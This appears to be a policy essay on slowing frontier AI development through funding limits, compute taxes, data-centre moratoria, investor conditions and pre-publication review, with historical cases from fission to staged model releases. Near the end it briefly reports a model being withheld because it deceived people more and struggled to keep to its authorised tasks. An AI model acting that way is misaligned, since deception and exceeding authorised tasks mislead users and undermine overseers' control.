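Even freezing compute on the first day of the takeoff period delays its end by little more than a year. A freeze one year in delays it by about five weeks, because by then the lab has four times the chips it started with and AI is doing much of the research. Cutting funds therefore works poorly as an emergency measure and needs to start early.

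A freeze on compute is also harsher than a freeze on spending. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, and old ones mostly keep working, so a company that spends the same amount every year still ends up with more compute. To hold compute constant, investors would have to limit their funding to little more than replacement chips.

The results depend heavily on Gan's square-root assumption. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, freezing compute at the start would stretch the same 18 months to about 61, and if compute didn't matter, the freeze would cause no delay. Estimates of how well labour can replace experimental compute are inconclusive so far. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make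 with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What happened when governments cut research money

Governments have withdrawn money from research fields before, including AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises. The council then stopped supporting AI research at all but a few universities. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when the government and industry launched the Alvey programme in response to Japan's plans for advanced computers. The programme was worth about £350 million over five years, only part of which went to AI.

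American funders cut back at around the same time. In 1966 an official panel, ALPAC, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Government agencies, which had spent about $20 million on it, withdrew most of their support. In the early 1970s, Congress pushed the Defense Department towards research with clear military uses. The department's research agency cancelled a contract worth about $3 million a year for speech recognition research at Carnegie Mellon University. In the 1980s, companies put new money into AI, hoping to profit from expert systems, which are programs that apply rules learned from human specialists.

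It is hard to say how much these cuts delayed AI. Some groups closed and some researchers left, but the computers of the 1970s were far too weak for most of what AI researchers were attempting, so more money might have changed little. The cuts show that a field can lose its main funder for about a decade and then recover quickly once somebody expects to profit from it or fears falling behind.

Economists have measured the effect of a funding restriction more carefully for human embryonic stem cells. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. This wasn't really a spending cut, since the government had not yet paid for any research on these cells. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations to estimate that American scientists' output fell 35 to 40% below what it would have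 been without the restriction.

Most of that shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came mainly from scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, and other states and private donors also funded it. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. A partial limit by one very large funder caused a substantial loss, but the loss lasted only a few years and fell hardest on researchers with the fewest alternatives.

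The United States tried a narrower measure in October 2014, when the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them. The agency lifted the pause in December 2017, after the government wrote new rules for reviewing such work.

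There is no comparable estimate of how much research the virus pause prevented. No large private funder took the government's place, which probably made the pause easier to sustain. The experiments had little commercial value, and a single agency paid for much of the American work. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from private investors who expect a profit, so a government that withdrew its grants would hardly slow them.

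## Which money could be withheld, and by whom?

Private companies, their customers and their investors pay for nearly all frontier AI, so governments have more power over what that money can buy than over the amount. For example, governments can tax chips and decide who may build a data centre. Lenders and shareholders provide far more money than governments, but there are so many of them that a company can easily replace one who refuses.

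### Where the money comes from

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times what they spent in 2024 (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Only part of this spending is for AI, and only part of that is for frontier models. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51 billion went to its cloud division. Developers such as Anthropic rent compute from these companies, so adding the developers' spending to the total would count some chips twice.

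Revenue still covers most of the spending. Over the year to September, the four companies together had $62 billion left after paying for their operations and capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, but it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

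The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023 (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a lower market estimate that uses different definitions. The Federal Reserve also found that seven large technology companies had made over $3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt, including leases that have yet to start and contracts under which a company pays whether or not it uses what it ordered.

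Companies are selling shares as well. Alphabet, Google's parent, has raised $84.75 billion this way, and Meta has raised $37.5 billion and prepared to raise up to $60 billion more, according to *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had described a smaller offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78, worth at most $64 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from private investors before it went public and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

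Government research money is tiny compared with company investment. In the third quarter, the four big companies spent about $2.3 billion a day on capital investment. The table shows how long other sums would last at that rate.

| Money | Amount | Time it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing, January to October 2026 | $680 billion | 298 days |
| Private investment in Anthropic before it went public | $141 billion | 62 days |
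| Alphabet's share sales | $84.75 billion | 37 days |
| Anthropic's share offering | $81 billion | 36 days |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 7 days |
| Yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation, for all sciences | About $9 billion | 4 days |
| Yearly budget proposed for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $84 million | 53 minutes |

### Research grants and government contracts

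A government that cuts research grants mostly hurts universities, whose scientists have few other ways to pay for chips or staff. The cuts would barely affect a frontier company.

In the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*, the economist Scott Wallsten doubts that AI needs more federal money when technology companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on it in 2025. But he objects to proposals that the White House and the House of Representatives made that year to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 55% and the National Institutes of Health's by 37%. He argues that AI grew out of research that nobody connected with it at the time. Reinforcement learning, for example, goes back to B. F. Skinner's experiments in training animals with rewards and punishments.

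If Wallsten is right, cutting funding for basic science would slow AI, but perhaps decades later. That wouldn't help anyone who wants more time before companies automate AI research, which some of their leaders expect by 2028.

Grant cuts would do more damage to safety research than to frontier capability research, particularly to safety research that companies have little reason to fund. A company benefits much more from making its own model reliable than from a tool that lets outsiders check whether it is keeping to a limit. In the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) therefore want the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency to set up programmes for such tools. If the government cut all AI grants, companies would do a larger share of the remaining safety research, much of it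 on their own products. The government could cut only the grants for capability research, but these are too small to make much difference to progress at the frontier.

Governments also buy AI, and could refuse to buy from companies that won't slow down. Other customers would soon replace most of the lost sales. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Contracts might work better as an incentive. A government could, for instance, buy only from companies that let outside evaluators in. The contract would still have to be worth more to the company than the speed it gave up.

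### Subsidies

Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. If a state with a 6% sales tax ended its exemption, a company that kept its budget the same would buy about 6% less equipment. That would put it about two weeks behind in Gan's race model, where a lab's compute doubles every six months. The company could also avoid the tax by building in a neighbouring state that kept its exemption, so a state that acted alone would mostly give up investment.

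Cheap loans matter little to the largest companies. If interest rates rose by one percentage point on all $680 billion of this year's debt, borrowers would pay another $6.8 billion a year, equal to three days of the four companies' capital spending. Smaller developers that build data centres with borrowed money have thinner margins, and some might have to stop.

Electricity is a stronger lever because companies can't always get more of it quickly, whatever they pay. Rich companies can afford the full cost of electricity for their data centres, but they can't run the chips if a government refuses to connect them to the grid. Supply delays already have a similar effect. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, even though it had more demand than it could serve.

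The argument for withdrawing subsidies rests on investors' expectations as well as on how many chips the subsidies pay for. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the American government is "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". She points to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which treats the race to develop frontier models as an existential battle with China. If investors expect the government to rescue AI companies, they will lend more cheaply and accept riskier projects. The companies can then build more than they would if they and their lenders had to bear every loss.

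A government would struggle to promise convincingly that it won't help failing AI companies. The Federal Reserve estimates the largest American banks' exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and related borrowers at close to $1 trillion, so a government that let AI companies fail might soon have to support the banks. Tighter limits on bank lending to AI projects could therefore reduce the implicit subsidy more than a promise would.

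People who favour public support argue that markets underinvest in what the country needs to stay ahead. Fist and colleagues want Congress to ensure that the United States has enough electricity for AI and that companies can build data centres there. They also want public money to protect model weights against theft and to defend against cyberattacks and biological threats. The case for funding this protection is strong, because private investors have little reason to pay for work that mostly benefits other people. The case for subsidising data centres is weaker, since companies are already raising hundreds of billions of dollars to build them. A government could fund the protective work and stop subsidising the rest, which is roughly what differential technological development recommends.

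### A tax on compute

A tax on compute would raise the price of chips, or of each hour that a company uses them. If it applied to every company in a country, none would fall behind a domestic rival by paying it, so the tax would avoid the main problem with voluntary restraint.

A tax on compute would have to be very high to make much difference. If it doubled the price and a company's budget stayed the same, the company could buy half as much compute. In Gan's model, losing half its research compute delays a lab by about four months. The lab's compute would go on doubling every six months from the lower level, so the government would have to double the price again every six months to stop it growing.

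A tax of a few per cent is also unlikely to deter a company that badly wants compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones and were the main reason for its operating loss.

A tax on all compute would also make AI more expensive for customers and safety researchers. Fist and colleagues want early policies to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and a general tax doesn't meet that standard. The government could tax only capability research, which would push companies towards the uses that reduce risk most in Gan's scenarios. But it would then need to know what each company does with its chips, and companies would have a strong reason to label capability research as something else. The audited reports on compute that Lifland proposed would help the government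 check. A tax would at least raise money, some of which could fund safety research.

### A moratorium on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which is separate from the superintelligence bill that Sanders unveiled with Greg Casar in September. A company can't get around a moratorium by raising more money, as it could with a tax or the loss of a subsidy. A moratorium may also appeal to people who don't worry about superintelligence because, as Berkowitz notes, data centres are unpopular, and much of the argument about them concerns electricity and water.

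A ban on new data centres wouldn't freeze compute completely. Companies could replace old chips in existing data centres with better ones, within the limits of their power supply. Frontier developers could also outbid hospitals, start-ups and other customers for the remaining capacity, so the ban might hold back ordinary uses of AI more than the research that people fear. Even a complete freeze at the start of Gan's takeoff period would delay its end by less than 14 months, and a partial freeze would delay it less.

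The effect of a moratorium would depend heavily on whether it covered projects that companies have already begun. The seven companies in the Federal Reserve's report have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to start. If a moratorium spared existing projects, compute could keep growing for years, and developers would have a reason to start as many more as possible before the law took effect. If it stopped them, developers and their lenders could quickly lose a great deal of money.

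Fist and colleagues oppose broad bans on new data centres as poorly reasoned. One advantage of a ban over a limit on research is that companies would have fewer chips when it ended. But for anyone mainly worried about automated AI research, a direct limit on that research would be better, if the government can check what companies are doing.

### Shareholders and lenders

Investors could use their money to demand a slower pace, but outside shareholders have little voting power at some of the most important companies. At Anthropic, the seven founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.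 Outside shareholders therefore can neither force these companies to slow down nor stop a founder from slowing them down. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, so its directors have some legal room to put safety before profit.

Shareholders who can't win a vote can refuse to buy shares, or sell the ones they own. This would slow a company only if so many refused to buy that it couldn't raise the money it needed. The response to Anthropic's offering suggests that such a refusal is a long way off. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company had told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still bought at least a quarter more stock by value than the company had planned to sell as of two days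 earlier.

They were also paying for the research that pacing is meant to restrain. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will adopt the rest of its pacing proposals only if the whole industry does.

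Lenders are in a better position to set conditions, because they negotiate the terms of each deal. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) argues that the pace of investment in AI infrastructure depends partly on whether investors keep buying new bonds. Brill manages bond portfolios at Invesco, which may hold some of this debt. He reports that lenders have begun to ask for faster repayment, more collateral and stronger protections in leases, and that they prefer finished data centres to ones still under construction.

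These conditions protect lenders against losing their money. A loan agreement could also require outside safety audits, or let the lender demand early repayment if a company breaks a pacing agreement. But a lender who insisted on such terms would have to compete with others who didn't. When Meta sold €9 billion of bonds in November, investors ordered a record €53 billion. Meta could have lost five sixths of those orders and still sold nearly every bond.

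If a few very large lenders together refused to fund AI companies, they could raise the cost of capital for the whole industry. Regulators could also require banks to hold more capital against AI loans. Safety conditions on loans would work best if they applied to every lender, so governments would need to impose them.

### When a company chooses not to raise money

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026. On 11 September, Sam Altman told *Fortune* that the offering wouldn't happen that year because "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that it may come in 2027 or later. Altman said he was happy to do the necessary safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman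 says*).

Safety may not have been the only reason. In June, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay and that a top consideration was the offering by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. SpaceX raised $85 billion, but its shares tumbled after an early rise. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) adds that markets were still volatile in September. A company that doubts the price it would get has a reason to wait, whatever it thinks about safety.

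Delaying a share offering doesn't by itself slow research, because OpenAI can still borrow, raise money privately and spend what it earns. The better argument for staying private is that it leaves the company freer to slow down later. Altman said that OpenAI has to be able to make decisions that aren't obviously in its shareholders' interest, and public shareholders might react badly to a pause that meant a quarter without growth.

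Going public also forces a company to reveal information that would help anyone trying to regulate it. Outsiders learned from Anthropic's filings how much it spends on short-term compute and that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. OpenAI's delay postpones similar disclosures.

Anthropic went ahead with its share offering two months after Amodei called for a slower pace. It had $131 billion on hand, so it was not close to running out of money, but it had also promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. These commitments may affect its pace more than the share sale does, because a company that must pay for compute whether or not it uses it will find idle chips very expensive. Anyone who wants companies to be able to slow down should therefore consider their contracts as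 well as their fundraising.

### Would a market crash do the same job?

Investors might slow AI unintentionally by losing confidence that it will pay. A mild version of this happened in October 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after disappointing results, erasing $500 billion of market value, and that Amazon's fell about 7%. Neither company cut its spending plans for 2026, and both still expected to spend more in 2027. When a company's share price falls, it raises less money from each new share it sells, but it keeps the cash it already has.

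A much larger loss of confidence could stop companies from borrowing. Brill expects the largest technology companies' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations by about $200 billion in 2027, with the gap closing by 2029. Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. If nobody would lend them the missing $200 billion or buy their shares, they would have to cut roughly a fifth of that spending or use their savings. Even after the cut, they would spend around $800 billion, more than in 2026. This estimate is rough, because the two forecasts cover slightly different companies and a crash would probably reduce revenue too. But it suggests that lenders and investors alone could slow the growth in these companies' spending without reversing it.

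Smaller developers would suffer much more. Many of them borrow to build data centres that a large company has promised to lease. If lenders lost confidence in those leases, developers couldn't replace loans as they came due, and half-finished projects would stop. Funds, insurers and banks would lose money and might cut back on other lending. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that these opaque arrangements could make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". In September and October, the Federal Reserve asked 23 people at banks, funds and other financial firms what might endanger the financial system. AI came up in 87% of the answers, compared with half in May.

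A crash would probably come at the wrong time for safety. Investors lose confidence when AI disappoints them and put in more money when its capabilities jump. So a market-driven slowdown would be most likely when models were improving slowly, and least likely just before companies automated AI research. A planned limit could take effect when models reached a dangerous level of capability, regardless of how profitable investors thought AI was.

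A funding crash would also cut different work than a well-designed limit would. A company short of cash has a reason to protect the work that brings in customers and cut safety research that doesn't, whereas a well-designed limit would move compute into safety research. The companies with the most cash would survive a crash, whether or not they were cautious, and could buy their failed rivals' chips and data centres cheaply. If that left fewer companies at the frontier, the race might become less intense, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms put a smaller share of their resources into speed when there are fewer of them.

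No one would control how a crash ended, either. Investors would return when they regained confidence, and much of the equipment would still be there. Google expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres seven to 40 years.

A planned slowdown could cause a financial crash. Investors have valued AI companies, and lenders have financed their data centres, assuming that AI will keep improving and that demand will grow with it. If a government suddenly limited the most capable models, share prices could fall and some developers might be unable to repay their loans. A limit that let companies keep serving customers would protect most of their revenue, and a gradual one would give lenders time to adjust. Any limit will be more expensive to impose if companies borrow more before it begins.

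## How does review before publication work, and what happened where it was tried?

Unlike a funding cut, which limits what a company can build, pre-publication review limits what others can learn or copy from the company's work. Scientists have tried it several times since 1939, and it has worked best in small fields whose members shared a goal and trusted the reviewers.

### How a review works

In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an organisation in which companies and researchers work out good practice for AI, held a dinner where groups of guests each played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley write in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that each panel had to judge an AI advance that had possible malicious uses and consisted of a research paper, code, training data and a trained model.

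A panel can treat these parts differently. A paper may explain an idea that only a rich company could use, but anyone with the model weights and enough chips can run the model. Test results can be dangerous too. If a company learns that its model can find flaws in widely used software, a full report would help attackers until somebody fixes the flaws.

Someone has to notice that a piece of work needs a review. Authors can ask for one, journal editors can refer papers that worry them, and companies can require approval for everything their staff publish. Funders can also set conditions. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a cryptography project that the US National Science Foundation funded in December 1980. The researcher had to report any result that might need to be secret and hold off publishing for up to 60 days while officials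 decided.

The reviewers may be the researchers themselves, their employer, an independent board or a government. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that a board drawn from a company's safety and security teams review work using a questionnaire about catastrophic risks. Such a board would understand the work, but its members would depend on the company for their salaries. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, thinks different kinds of harm may need different reviewers.

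The guests at the dinner asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, and whether people could have the good uses without the bad ones. Crootof also considers accidents and slow damage to society, and asks whether the harm would be permanent and whether its victims would know about it. Reviewers have to weigh all this against what people would lose if the work stayed secret.

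If other labs are close behind, refusing to publish may delay the knowledge by only a few months or years, so reviewers need to ask what anybody could do with that time. In computer security, the standard practice is to tell the software's maker about a flaw privately and publish once the maker has had time to fix it. This works less well for a problem such as fake video, which no single company can fix.

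The panel can then clear the work, delay it, remove the details most useful for misuse, share the full version with trusted people, or withhold it altogether. It can also recommend a staged release. Withholding is easier to correct than publishing, because a company can publish later but can't take back what people have already copied. Crootof warns that applying this argument strictly would also hold back much useful research.

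### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, two each for researchers, for their managers, and for conferences and journals.

1. Researchers should report how large an advance they have made and why they pursued it, what its consequences might be, and how much compute they used. The last figure helps others judge who could repeat the work.
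2. They should make it normal to discuss harmful consequences with colleagues, for example in seminars.
3. Managers should review possible harms early, while a project can still change.
4. They should praise people who point out such harms, even when the news is unwelcome.
5. Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have thought about consequences.
6. They should set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be too risky to publish as they stand.

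Ordinary reviewers would mark how well a paper discusses its dangers, and a different panel would decide whether it was safe to publish. The two jobs are separate because authors would leave out the worst dangers if an honest list could get a paper rejected.

These measures seem unlikely to restrain a frontier company. A conference can review only what a company submits, and the Partnership on AI notes that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. Reviewers are also short of time, and researchers disagree about which work is risky. The Partnership suggested sorting research into risk levels, as biologists do with laboratories, and exploring an advisory body like the one American biologists have. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) had proposed that publishers record the papers they reject as too dangerous, which would at least show outsiders how often this happens.

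After the 2019 dinner, the organisers surveyed 20 AI researchers and found no agreement on whether to review work before publication. One group thought openness was best in almost all cases, another thought review might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. The researchers agreed that if the field restricted openness, everyone should follow the same rules. Leibowicz and her co-authors call the sample unscientific, and it is too small to show which view was most common.

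### Physicists and fission, 1939–1940

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may release more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw in early 1939 that this might make a bomb possible. He and a few other refugees from Europe wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs their plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies.

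Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as the French knew, only two refugees were promoting. His team needed to be first if it was to raise money for nuclear power. An American news service had also wrongly suggested that a Washington laboratory had beaten the team to an important result.

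The French refusal was enough to ruin the plan. On 22 April 1939, the French published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper helped to start government-backed research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Szilard kept trying, and in 1940 he held back his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that pointed towards plutonium. Enrico Fermi had found that carbon was suitable for use in a reactor. He thought it absurd to hide the result but did so when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

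That June, the *Physical Review* printed a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium. Its authors hadn't seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before they printed them. He forwarded doubtful ones to a committee of scientists, which cleared the harmless papers and withheld the rest. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

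Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, calls the arrangement very successful and stresses that it was purely voluntary. The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945. The secrecy was not meant to be permanent, and in 1946 the army itself wanted to release whatever it safely could, according to APS News (2024).

Circumstances had changed by the time Breit proposed his plan, which was not much cleverer than Szilard's. German troops were defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had also stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, so the Americans no longer needed Joliot's consent.

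### Cryptography papers and the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful new codes. In 1977, an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the organisers of a conference that its cryptography papers might break export law. The next year, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, an engineer in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face two years in prison. The office withdrew the order after protests.

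A group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's chief lawyer, then looked for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they couldn't tell how much secrecy the country needed. Under the voluntary system that began in 1981, the NSA invited authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. The agency would return the papers promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, but didn't have to follow its decision. The NSA's director appointed two of the members and the president's science adviser appointed the other three.

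By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction.

The system put very little burden on researchers, but it is less clear how much it protected. An author with a dangerous paper could choose not to send it, and the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through this way as more people joined the field. Davida, who sat on the group, objected that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one, and that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real codes.

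### The bird-flu papers, 2011–2012

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on how H5N1 bird flu could come to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to understand how a pandemic might start, but critics feared that the papers would help someone cause one.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent panel that advises the US government, recommended in December that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Only selected scientists would have received the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. But no workable system existed for deciding who could see them, and creating one raised difficult legal questions.

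The authors then presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting and revised their papers. On 30 March 2012, the board changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone cause harm in the near future. It expected them to help somewhat with tracking the virus, and worried that secrecy would damage cooperation with countries where it was spreading.

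The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately and doubted that its benefits would come soon. All 18 voters reviewed the same manuscript and still disagreed, so a panel of experts may not settle even the factual question of how dangerous a paper is. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that one of the voters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, later criticised how the board reached its decision. *Science* published Fouchier's paper that June.

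The Partnership on AI points out that nobody knows whether the authors and journals would have followed the board's original advice, because the board reversed itself. The board also saw the papers very late, when the scientists had already done the experiments and expected to publish. It said that reviewers should look for such problems early in a project, and a new American policy that spring applied this to federally funded research. Leading flu scientists had meanwhile agreed to pause similar experiments, as The Intercept (2022) reports. Two years after they agreed, the government paused new federal funding for some of these experiments.

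### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text. It published only a small version at first because it worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, says that releasing progressively larger models in stages leaves time between releases to analyse their risks and benefits. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

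Outside researchers tested GPT-2 between stages of its release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Another team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

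When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because staged release worked or because the model was never very dangerous. Some critics had accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also held back a model, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review.

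OpenAI's restraint over GPT-2 held for about half a year, and only because people who could have broken it chose not to. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full version. Several developers deliberately copied OpenAI's caution. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, replicated the full model and at first planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He changed his mind because he wanted to support responsible norms. Others released larger models between August and November.

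### What companies do now

Google DeepMind once published much of its best work. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Current and former staff said the aim was to protect Google's position. They also said the company had held back research showing weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

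Withholding research on a model's weaknesses serves a different purpose from pre-publication review, though the two look similar. That research is often what outsiders most need to make AI safer. Anthropic, by contrast, said in 2023 that it rarely published capability research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Outsiders can't easily tell the motives apart, because both policies also keep useful methods from rivals. Crootof suggests that companies at least disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding the rest, so others can judge whether those reasons are believable.

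Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the most important recent case of staged access. On 7 April 2026, the company gave the model to roughly 50 partners instead of releasing it publicly. Mythos had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later, the company released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards.

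Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US government export-control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the preview version, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. In late June, the government allowed limited access to Mythos 5.

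Anthropic now offers two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, while only approved organisations can use Mythos, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). On 30 November, the company extended access to the current version, Mythos 5.2, to verified security teams in the American public sector.

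GPT-2's staged release gave the public bigger models over time, while Mythos's gave a widening circle of people access to one very capable model, starting with users who had a specific job to do. The Mythos approach is much closer to how security researchers disclose flaws. The 10,000 flaws found in two months suggest that the time was useful, though a flaw does less harm only once somebody has fixed it. Neither approach stops a company from using its own unreleased model for research, so staged release can protect the public from misuse while capability research continues at full speed.

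A company can also decide not to release a model. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI did withhold a product, but it was judging itself, and customers had to wait only weeks for a replacement.

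Some developers of AI for biology take precautions before training a model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it released in 2025. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold was a thousand times lower than the one for general models. The order did not require companies to get permission to publish, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

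### When authors accept a judge

Cryptography was easy to review. Wallerstein counts only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself, so it could tell which papers mattered. Wallerstein warns that other fields rarely have these advantages. Fission had most of them, since few laboratories could do the key experiments and the people judging the papers were fellow scientists.

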